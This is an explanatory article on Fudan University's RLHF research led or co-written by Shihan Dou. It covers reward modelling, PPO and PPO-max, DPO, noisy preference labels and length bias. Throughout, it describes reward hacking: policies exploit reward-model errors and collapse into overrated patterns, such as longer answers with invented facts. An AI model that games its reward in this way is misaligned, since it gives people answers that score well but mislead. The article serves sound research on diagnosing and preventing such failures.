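# What Shihan Dou's Fudan research shows about how RLHF fails

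## The five papers and the training method they study

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to give answers that this network scores highly. OpenAI used the method to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and a 2026 survey by Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as a central framework for aligning language models with human preferences. The method is also easy to get wrong, and between July 2023 and February 2024, researchers at Fudan University's natural language processing (NLP) laboratory in Shanghai released five papers on how it fails and how to repair it. Shihan Dou, then a graduate student in the laboratory, co-wrote all five.

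### Who wrote the papers

The series opened in July 2023 with *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, by Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023). It examines why the reinforcement learning stage collapses and proposes a more stable method, PPO-max. Dou shares first authorship with Rui Zheng and Songyang Gao and is one of four corresponding authors. Three of the co-authors worked at ByteDance.

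Two papers followed in October 2023, both led by Wei Shen and Rui Zheng, with Dou as fifth author. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) examines reward models that score answers higher for being longer. The bibliography dblp lists it in the Findings volume of EMNLP 2023, a major NLP conference. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) examines models that neglect difficult prompts. Shen and Zheng did the second study as interns at ByteDance, with ByteDance co-authors.

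*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, by Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), appeared in January 2024 and addresses mislabelled comparisons and reward models that perform poorly on unfamiliar answers. Binghai Wang, Rui Zheng, Lu Chen and Yan Liu contributed equally. Dou is again the fifth author, and two co-authors came from Hikvision, a maker of surveillance equipment. *StepCoder*, by Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), followed in February 2024. It applies reinforcement learning to code generation and takes its reward from a compiler and unit tests. Dou shares first authorship with Yan Liu and is a corresponding author. Two other authors were at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and at KTH in Stockholm.

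The five papers are a laboratory's work, and Dou led or co-led two of them. Dou, Rui Zheng, Wei Shen, Tao Gui, Qi Zhang and Xuanjing Huang co-wrote all five. Huang heads the laboratory and, according to a speaker biography on Underline, a site for conference talks, advised Dou's graduate studies.

Dou's more recent lead-author work is mostly about evaluation. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) tests whether a model can learn new rules and facts from material in its prompt. *CL-bench Life* (Dou, Shen and colleagues, April 2026) extends the idea to group chats, personal notes and activity logs. Both papers list Tencent's Hunyuan team and Fudan University without matching authors to institutions, so Dou's exact position is unclear, but Dou clearly has a connection to Tencent, because Hugging Face's page for Shihan Dou shows Dou publishing the second dataset under Tencent's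 account. Dou also still works on reward models and reinforcement learning. The ACL Anthology's *Shihan Dou* page lists several 2026 papers on these subjects with Dou as a co-author, including one on training that can withstand noisy rewards.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

RLHF starts with a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good answers, often written by people, and train the model to imitate those answers. The result is the SFT model.

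Liu and colleagues point out that imitation is limited because good demonstrations are expensive and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct answer that somebody could write out. Comparing two answers is usually easier than writing an ideal one, so the second stage gathers preference pairs. The SFT model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person labels one as chosen and the other as rejected. In one of the survey's examples, two different models answer the question of who the president of South Africa is. The rejected answer is "Jacob Zuma", while the chosen one names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a current source.

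A choice between two answers is not yet a score. To get from one to the other, all the Fudan papers that train a reward model rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden numerical quality, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the gap between their qualities. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the chosen answer, $y_r$ for the rejected answer and $r(x,y)$ for the score of an answer. Then

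$$
p(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{\exp r(x,y_c)}{\exp r(x,y_c) + \exp r(x,y_r)} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),
$$

where $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%.

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Adding the same amount to both changes nothing, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward. The model also treats all labels as reflecting a single scale of quality, whoever gave them. That is a strong assumption when annotators disagree about what makes a good answer.

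The reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Its builders typically take a language model, remove the final layer that predicts tokens and add a layer that outputs a single number for the whole answer. They then adjust its parameters $\psi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the negative log-likelihood

$$
\mathcal{L}(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\psi(x,y_c) - r_\psi(x,y_r)\big)\Big].
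$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labelled pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. A pair that the reward model orders correctly with a gap of 3 adds only about 0.05 to the loss. The same gap in the wrong direction adds about 3.05. Confident disagreement with a label is thus very costly, and that holds when the label itself is wrong, which is one reason mislabelled pairs matter so much. (Readers who go back to the originals will meet two misprints. The first *Secrets* report drops the minus sign where it first states the loss, and the second puts the rejected answer twice in the Bradley–Terry denominator.)

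### Optimising the language model with PPO

In the third stage, the language model becomes a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Without safeguards, this process can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy earns a high score without the quality that the score is meant to measure. Shen and colleagues, who also call this reward gaming, connect it to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The reward model has learned from a limited set of answers. As the policy is optimised for high scores, it will produce some answers unlike any in that set, and the scores for those answers may be unreliable.

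The standard precaution is a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and RLHF subtracts it from the reward:

$$
r_{\text{total}}(x,y) = r_\psi(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).
$$

In this formula, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its current parameters $\theta$, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over answers sampled from the policy. If the policy makes an answer ten times as likely as the SFT model does, the logarithm is about 2.3. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Shen and colleagues chose, the deduction for that answer is about 0.12.

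Wang and colleagues give the penalty two purposes. It preserves variety, because a policy that settles on a few high-scoring answers moves far from the SFT model and incurs a larger penalty. It also keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The penalty does not improve the reward model. A low $\beta$ leaves room for the policy to exploit the reward model, while a high $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the SFT model.

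Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), is the usual algorithm for this stage. It treats an answer as a sequence of decisions. At step $t$, the state $s_t$ is the conversation and the answer so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The reward model scores only the complete answer, so PPO has to divide the credit among perhaps hundreds of tokens.

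A further network, the critic, helps with that. It predicts $V(s_t)$, the total reward to expect from a given state, and it learns by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that actually follow. Comparing the two gives the advantage, an estimate of how much better a token turned out than the policy's average choice at that point. Zheng and colleagues compute it with a method called generalized advantage estimation. Its building block is a one-step surprise,

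$$
\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),
$$

where $r_t$ is the reward received at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. The advantage adds up present and future surprises with shrinking weights: $\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$. With $\lambda = 0$ only the immediate surprise counts, so any error in the critic goes straight into the estimate. With $\lambda = 1$ the estimate rests on the full observed reward, which is less biased but much noisier. Practitioners choose something in between.

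PPO then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one, within limits. Let $\rho_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)$ be the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. PPO maximises the clipped objective

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{clip}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big].
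$$

The average runs over the sampled tokens, and the clip function holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token whose advantage is $+1$, the objective stays at 1.2 once the ratio passes 1.2, so raising the probability further gains nothing. For a token with an advantage of $-1$, lowering the probability gains nothing once the ratio falls below 0.8. But if that token's probability has risen, for example to a ratio of 1.5, the minimum selects the unclipped value of $-1.5$, and the full incentive to lower the probability remains. Taking the minimum makes the objective a pessimistic estimate of the improvement.

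The clip and the KL penalty are easy to confuse because both restrain changes to the policy. The clip restrains how much each update changes the policy relative to its own recent version, while the KL penalty restrains the total change from the SFT model. Many small updates, each within the clip, can still add up to a large change.

PPO uses a lot of memory because it has to keep four networks loaded at once. Zheng and colleagues set them up as follows.

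| Network | Starting point | Changes during PPO? | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | SFT model | Yes | Writes the answers |
| Critic | Reward model | Yes | Predicts future reward |
| Reward model | Trained on preference pairs | No | Scores finished answers |
| Reference model | SFT model | No | Anchors the KL penalty |

In the main experiments, each network has about 7 billion parameters, for a total of about 28 billion. Of the five papers, only StepCoder replaces the learned reward model with program checks, though it keeps PPO and the KL penalty.

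### The shortcut: Direct Preference Optimization

Two months before the first Fudan paper, a Stanford group had proposed doing without most of this machinery. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin from the same goal, which is to maximise reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. For any reward function $r$, that problem has an exact solution:

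$$
\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).
$$

The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. The smaller $\beta$ is, the stronger this reweighting. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the results sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ requires summing over every possible answer to the prompt, so the formula is of little direct use.

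The trick is to run it backwards. Solving for the reward gives

$$
r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).
$$

The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is identical for both answers, and it cancels. What remains is the probability of a human choice in terms of two language models, with no separate reward function in sight. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and applying the same negative log-likelihood as before yields the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

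$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right].
$$

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The effect is strongest on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

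DPO removes the reward model and the critic. It keeps the policy and the reference model, but the policy no longer has to generate new answers during training, which saves much computation. DPO still has an implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, learned from the same human labels under the same Bradley–Terry assumption. Its equivalence to RLHF holds only for ideal solutions. In practice, DPO fits a fixed set of answers, while PPO keeps generating new ones and scoring them with the reward model, which can help or hurt.

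RLHF with PPO can therefore go wrong in the optimiser, in the reward model, or in its coverage of hard inputs.

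## Why PPO training collapses, and what PPO-max changes

Zheng and colleagues first ran plain PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model, using 8,000 prompts that test harmlessness and 20,000 that test helpfulness. The usual metrics looked healthy, as the reward kept rising and the training loss converged. But when people and GPT-4 compared the PPO model's answers with the SFT model's, they saw no matching improvement.

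Neither curve can reveal reward hacking, because both depend on the reward model's scores. The critic's part of the loss, for instance, falls when the critic predicts the reward accurately, and it can predict a mistaken reward as accurately as a sound one.

On a Chinese test prompt about who the gymnast Zou Kai is, the reward model scored a longer answer with an invented biography well above a short, accurate one. If the policy happens to produce a style that the reward model overrates, PPO makes that style more likely, and the next batch of answers contains more of it. Eventually the policy falls into a few fixed patterns of overrated answers, which Zheng and colleagues call pattern collapse. The scores keep roughly the same distribution while training is stable, but develop a long tail after the collapse. Zheng and colleagues argue that the best model should come from before the collapse,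 even though the reward is higher afterwards.

### Three better warning signs

The group compared good and bad runs and found three measurements that track a collapse better than reward or loss does. One is the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model, which rises during a collapse.

Another is perplexity, which measures how uncertain the policy is about its own words. For an answer of $T$ tokens it is

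$$
\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big).
$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the policy is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In a collapse, perplexity falls because the policy repeats patterns to which it now assigns high probability. The remaining sign is an increase in answer length, which occurs because this reward model tends to overrate long answers.

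Early changes in response length and perplexity do not alone show that a run is failing, because both moved in similar ways early in every run, including the stable ones. The researchers suspect that this reflects a bias in the reward model. The reward model's accuracy is not a substitute for these measures. After 200 training steps, the model was about as accurate as after a full pass through the data, but PPO runs that started from the 200-step version gave unsatisfactory results.

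### What the group tested

Researchers had developed many tricks for stabilising PPO in games and simulated robotics, but nobody knew which would work for language models. The Fudan group tried them in turn.

One set of tricks limits the reward itself. Normalisation subtracts the running mean $\bar{r}$ of past rewards and divides by their standard deviation $s$, and clipping then cuts off anything beyond a threshold $\delta$:

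$$
\tilde{r} = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{r-\bar{r}}{s},\,-\delta,\,\delta\Big).
$$

Suppose the running mean is 1.0, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.8. A raw reward of 1.3 becomes 0.6 after normalization. A raw reward of 3.0 becomes 4.0, which is then clipped to 0.8. Clipping reduces the second reward from almost seven times the first to only a third more, so a single extremely high score can no longer dominate an update.

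This made training steadier, but only for a while. With $\delta = 0.3$, the warning signs still rose slowly, and the researchers expected longer training to end in collapse. Looser thresholds produced higher rewards later in training, but no corresponding gain in human evaluation.

The token-level KL penalty had a more lasting effect. It penalizes the policy at each token where it drifts from the SFT model. Anthropic had earlier used a weight of 0.001 and found no significant effect. Zheng and colleagues used 0.05, fifty times as much, and found the penalty critical for long runs. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since Anthropic's penalty may have been too small to have a noticeable effect. When Zheng and colleagues varied the weight, each increase lowered both the reward and the drift. They also report that answers improved significantly while the divergence from the SFT model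 stayed close to zero.

Pre-training the critic also made training more stable. The critic starts as a copy of the reward model, which was trained to score whole answers, but during PPO it has to evaluate unfinished ones. The group trained the critic alone until its prediction error was near zero, and only then began to update the policy. This made the early advantage estimates more reliable.

The other verdicts are simpler.

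| Change | What it does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reward scaling | Divides rewards by a running standard deviation, with no clip | No clear effect |
| Advantage clipping | Normalises and limits the advantages | Similar to reward clipping, but harder to tune |
| Entropy bonus | Rewards the policy for varied output | Can work, but a 10% change in one threshold made training fail |
| Different PPO clip ranges | Limit each update more or less tightly | Little effect, and less stable than a KL penalty |
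| Critic copied from the SFT model | Replaces the copy of the reward model | Similar final results |
| No supervised fine-tuning | Starts PPO from the pretrained model | Fails, with a severe loss of language ability |

PPO-max is the group's name for the combination that it settled on. It has seven parts:

- It normalises rewards with running statistics and clips them.
- It adds the token-level KL penalty.
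- It starts the critic from the reward model and pre-trains it.
- It clips the critic's loss.
- It limits the overall size of each gradient step.
- It keeps only a small buffer of past answers, so that the policy learns from recent ones.
- It mixes ordinary pretraining text into the training, to preserve general language skills.

Training with PPO-max stayed stable for 10,000 steps. It is harder to say how much each part contributes, because the group tested most of them separately and did not remove them one by one from the finished recipe. In the appendix, the group advises against mixing the various ways of rescaling and clipping. It names two combinations that converged, but PPO-max matches neither exactly.

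### How good the resulting models were

On harmlessness, human judges preferred the English PPO-max model to its SFT starting point in 62% of comparisons and the SFT model in 5%, with the rest ties. On helpfulness, the split was 44% to 30%. GPT-4's judgments were broadly similar, but with more ties on harmful prompts.

The group also compared its models with ChatGPT (the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5) on harmlessness, using GPT-4 as the judge. After RLHF, the English model lost 24% of comparisons, down from 45%, and the Chinese model lost 29%, down from 37%. That is real progress, but the group overstates it in the paper's introduction by calling the alignment performance "comparable" to ChatGPT's. The group didn't compare the models on helpfulness, and it acknowledges in the results section that they still lag behind ChatGPT.

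PPO also lowered scores on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese across 52 subjects. Mixing in pretraining data made the drop smaller. The paper lists this mixing as part of PPO-max but reports separate results for "PPO-max" and the version with pretraining data.

None of these evaluations compares PPO-max with plain PPO. The evidence that PPO-max is better comes mainly from its training curves, and the researchers acknowledge that they aimed for stability rather than the best final performance. They also worked mostly with 7-billion-parameter models and did not study how model size or the amount of data affects the results.

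### Stable training without the penalty

Six months later, Wang and colleagues at the same laboratory trained Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters for 2,000 iterations without the KL penalty, using several reward models. They had trained three of the reward models on preference data after reversing or softening labels that looked wrong. They had trained two others on the original labels, one of them with an improved loss function.

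With both reward models trained on the original labels, the policy's KL divergence rose sharply late in training and fluctuated heavily. With the three trained on denoised labels, it rose linearly, and perplexity was also steadier. One of the two models trained on the original labels used the improved loss, so the stability came from cleaner labels and not from the better loss alone.

If PPO were unstable in itself, cleaner labels should not have helped so much. More plausibly, errors in the reward model start the trouble and PPO amplifies them. If so, the KL penalty the first paper recommends helps by slowing the policy's movement toward answers the reward model misjudges.

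Still, the experiment does not show that the penalty is unnecessary. The curve still rose, though in a straight line, and the runs were shorter than the 10,000 steps of the PPO-max demonstration. The two studies also used different base models and data. In the same paper, the group went back to a penalty of 0.05 and a reward clip of 0.8 when it retrained the reward model over several rounds.

### DPO can over-optimise too

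If reward model errors cause the collapse, removing the reward model might prevent it. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven settings of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones.

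All three methods over-optimised. As the policy moved away from the reference model, its win rate rose, peaked and fell. A curve that earlier researchers had fitted to conventional RLHF described the pattern well:

$$
R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},
$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and any further movement makes the model worse. When $\beta$ was low, so that the policy could move freely, the best results often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest models deteriorated soonest. IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever larger one, held up best.

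This happens partly because the DPO loss compares the two recorded answers and places little constraint on anything else, so training can lower the loss while shifting probability to answers that appear nowhere in the data. As with PPO, the training metrics for DPO and SLiC were a poor guide, since neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward had much relation to the quality of the summaries. Someone who trains with DPO still has to monitor the KL divergence and stop training in time.

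### Dropping the critic

A different simplification keeps reinforcement learning and removes the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and judges each one against the others. If the group's rewards are $r_1,\dots,r_G$, every token in answer $i$ receives the advantage

$$
\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.
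$$

If two of four answers are right (reward 1) and two are wrong (reward 0), the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. The right answers get an advantage of $+1$ and the wrong ones $-1$.

The formula resembles PPO-max's reward normalisation, except that it compares answers to the same prompt instead of using a running average over all prompts. Because it needs no critic, it makes critic pre-training irrelevant and would remove one of the four equal-sized networks in the Fudan set-up. DeepSeek's researchers give a second reason for dropping the critic: it is hard to train one that is accurate at every token when the reward usually arrives only at the last.

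GRPO has its own weakness. If all four answers to a prompt get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the quality of the advantage estimate depends on group size and on how varied the rewards are. At first, GRPO otherwise stayed close to the Fudan recipe. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model and a KL weight of 0.04, close to PPO-max's 0.05, though it put the penalty in the loss instead of the reward.

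### Dropping the KL penalty

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed the KL penalty altogether. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a verifiable reward, $+1$ for a correct final answer and $-1$ otherwise. The paper argues that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point, and that the penalty hinders this. The model scored 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. The paper breaks down that gain across five other changes but does not isolate the effect of removing the penalty, so the result shows only that training can succeed without the penalty.

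*DAPO* also suggests that a faulty reward model doesn't cause every collapse. In early runs with plain PPO or GRPO, the policy's output quickly lost variety, and sampled answers to some prompts were nearly identical. The reward was computed by checking the final answer against a known solution, so a learned reward model is unlikely to be the cause. *DAPO* traces the problem to PPO's clip. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the clip removes the incentive to raise it further, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. This makes it easier for likely tokens to become dominant than for unlikely ones to become more probable. Raising only the upper limit, to 0.28, restored much of the variety.

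*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) replaces clipping with a smooth quadratic penalty. It matched methods that use clipping on reasoning benchmarks and stayed stable for longer.

Limiting the reward has worked better. *ConfClip* (2025) weights rewards by the model's confidence and clips the result. Without the clip, the model produced only wrong answers after a few training steps.

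### Does the type of reward decide?

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of Nvidia reasoning models, provides the closest test of whether learned rewards need a KL penalty and verifiable ones do not. Its developers set the penalty to zero for mathematics and code, where programs check the answers. When they trained on human preferences, whether they needed the penalty depended on the reward model.

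Training collapsed early with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The developers recommend a small KL penalty, a loss that weights all answers equally regardless of length, and a squashing function that keeps rewards between $-1$ and 1, much like the Fudan clip. The number of stable steps rose from 350 to 950. All the runs in that comparison already had the KL penalty, so the improvement came from the other two changes.

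With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without any of the three. The model trained without them scored 91.0 on ArenaHard, a test of difficult user requests, compared with 90.0 for the model trained with them. This experiment used a different policy model, and the developers took their prompts from the reward model's training data because unfamiliar prompts often led to instability or collapse. Even so, a learned reward evidently does not always require a penalty.

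The KL penalty can also fail to prevent collapse when the reward is bad. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studied rewards based on a model's certainty about its own output, with no outside check, and found that the penalty only delayed the collapse. Answers became shorter in those runs but longer in Fudan's, so a sudden change in length is a more general warning sign than growth. *ProofVerifier* (2026), which trains models to check mathematical proofs, reports occasional collapses despite a KL weight of 0.05, with accuracy dropping suddenly as output length changed sharply. Shortly before these collapses, the reasoning often became visibly odd, though the final verdict could still be correct.

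A penalty may itself add instability. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that the penalty's gradient can grow without limit when the reference model gives a token a probability close to zero. Its experiments use GRPO, which puts the penalty in the loss, so the finding may not carry over to PPO-max.

These results suggest that the need for a KL penalty depends on how accurate the reward stays on the answers the policy learns to write. A program that checks final answers usually stays accurate, a large reward model can on familiar prompts, and a small one trained on noisy labels often does not. That would explain why Zheng and colleagues found the penalty critical and *DAPO* could leave it out. This is an inference, since none of these studies changed the type of reward while keeping the model, prompts and algorithm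 the same.

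## What reward models get wrong: labels, length and shifting outputs

A reward model learns from human comparisons, which people often disagree about. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on only about 63% of comparisons, and OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another on about 73%. Wang and colleagues cite both figures in the second *Secrets* paper, where they try to find the bad labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of about 170,000 comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness.

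### Finding and repairing suspicious labels

They trained ten reward models on the same data, changing only the order of the examples. For each pair $i$ they then averaged the gap between the two scores:

$$
\hat{\mu}_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\Big[r_{\psi_m}(x_i,y_{c,i}) - r_{\psi_m}(x_i,y_{r,i})\Big].
$$

This average is the preference strength. A negative value means the ten models, on average, scored the rejected answer higher than the chosen one. This happened for about 25% of the pairs, even though all ten models had trained on those labels.

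In one such pair, the user asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the annotator preferred the reply "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible study tips. The average gap is $-5.86$, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the annotator's choice a probability of $1/(1+e^{5.86})$, or about 0.3%. In a clear-cut pair, where the chosen answer refuses to give out a singer's home address and the rejected one supplies it, the gap is 9.16. In a third pair, the two answers are similar follow-up questions about a running routine, and the gap is 0.0027, which puts the probability at about 50%.

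As an outside check, the researchers had GPT-4 label the validation pairs, which they had sorted by preference strength into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 16.4% of pairs in the lowest group and 95.6% in the highest. Where preference strength was near zero, agreement was 54.4%, so a slightly negative value is weak evidence that a label is wrong.

The group also trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the data. The models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. The model trained on the strongest tenth was not the best. Its training loss quickly fell to zero, which the researchers take as a sign that it had learned superficial patterns.

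The simplest repair is label flipping, which swaps the chosen and rejected answers in suspicious pairs. Label smoothing keeps the label but treats it as less than certain. If $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded choice, the loss becomes

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{LS}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\alpha)\log p + \alpha\log(1-p)\big],
$$

which is lowest at $p = 1-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, for instance, the ideal score gap is $\log 9$, or about 2.2, and any wider gap raises the loss. A wrong label can then no longer push the scores ever further apart.

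The remaining repair, an adaptive margin, demands a wider gap from pairs with a stronger preference. The paper prints the margin outside the logistic function, where it would be a constant with no gradient and so no effect on training. The intended form is presumably

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\psi(x,y_c) - r_\psi(x,y_r) - \hat{\mu}(x,y)\big)\big].
$$

If a reward model scores the preferred response 2 points above the rejected one, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss without a margin, but 0.69 with a margin of 2, so training keeps widening the gap.

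The group tested flipping alone, the margin alone, and the margin combined with either flipping or smoothing. It trained a policy with each reward model and had GPT-4 judge the answers to 100 harmful and 100 ordinary prompts. All four methods clearly beat the standard reward model on harmful prompts, and by less on ordinary ones. The researchers suspect that the labels for harmful prompts were noisier, and that learning to be harmless may conflict with learning to be helpful.

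Several of them developed the idea further without Dou. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) again use score gaps to judge data quality and report better alignment on several preference datasets.

### A wrong label or a minority view?

The reward models' vote doesn't separate labeling errors from sincere minority preferences. If one annotator in five prefers blunt answers, the other four still supply most of the data, so all ten reward models learn to score blunt answers lower. The vote then flags the fifth annotator's honest choices as errors. GPT-4's agreement with the vote doesn't show that these choices are errors, because its judgments may reflect the same majority preference.

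The ten models' scores aren't independent either. The models were trained on the same labels, so they are likely to share the same biases. In the study-tips example, the answer they score higher is also much longer.

Some of the disputed labels probably follow a pattern, which could be a careless habit common among annotators or a real difference in taste. On the original validation labels, the reward models trained without denoising did better than the denoised ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to noise, but a model cannot predict random mistakes in labels it has never seen. If the errors were random, removing them from the training data should have helped on the original validation labels too.

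PRISM, a later paper by Yuhang Zhou, Dou and others (2026), addresses this problem by replacing the single score with a mixture of bell curves. According to the abstract on the ACL Anthology's *Shihan Dou* page, different curves come to represent conflicting preferences, and their widths represent uncertainty, which limits how much reinforcement learning relies on an uncertain score. The abstract reports higher accuracy and less reward hacking than with single-score models. PRISM still learns from pairwise comparisons, so it has to infer the conflicting preferences without labels showing who holds them.

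### Noisy labels under DPO

The standard DPO loss treats every label as correct. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) reversed some of the labels and found that standard DPO performed worse as they reversed more.

Some corrections for DPO resemble the Fudan group's. Conservative DPO smooths the labels, and a variant called rDPO corrects the loss for a known error rate, but both treat every pair alike. Luo and colleagues instead give each pair its own reliability weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. If $p_i$ is the model's probability for the recorded choice, the loss uses

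$$
w_i\,p_i + (1-w_i)(1-p_i).
$$

At $w_i = 1$ this is ordinary DPO, at $w_i = \tfrac12$ the pair has no influence, and at $w_i = 0$ the label is reversed. Training estimates the weights along with the policy and leaves most of them at exactly 1. With 10–30% of labels flipped, the win rate did not fall as the noise grew, and it was higher than ordinary DPO's on clean labels.

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on any such method. Even if the true preference gap $d$ is known, and a flipped label is as likely as a correct one, judging from a single annotation whether the label is flipped has an error rate of at least $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. For a gap of 1, that is 27%. Reliably finding every flipped label among $n$ pairs requires gaps of around $\log n$, or about 12 for HH-RLHF. Even the home-address pair has a smaller gap, 9.16, if the reward models' gaps are taken as true. Denoising can therefore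 remove many bad labels, but one annotation per pair does not provide enough information to identify them all.

### Answers that grow longer

A reward model can learn to reward length itself, even from sincere labels. This may happen if annotators choose the longer answer somewhat more often, perhaps because it contains more information. Shen and colleagues found that their ordinary reward model tended to score longer answers higher, and that answers kept getting longer throughout PPO training.

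Their remedy is a product of experts, which trains two models jointly so that each can specialise. The main expert has 7 billion parameters and the "bias-only" expert has 560 million. The smaller model has a higher learning rate, and random noise is added to its token embeddings. The noise obscures an answer's meaning but doesn't change its length, so the small model should mostly learn from length. After training, the group discards the small model and uses only the main expert for PPO.

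The printed formula takes logarithms of the reward scores, which does not work for negative scores. In the usual version of the technique, the two experts' score gaps add up:

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta_{\text{main}} + \Delta_{\text{bias}})\big].
$$

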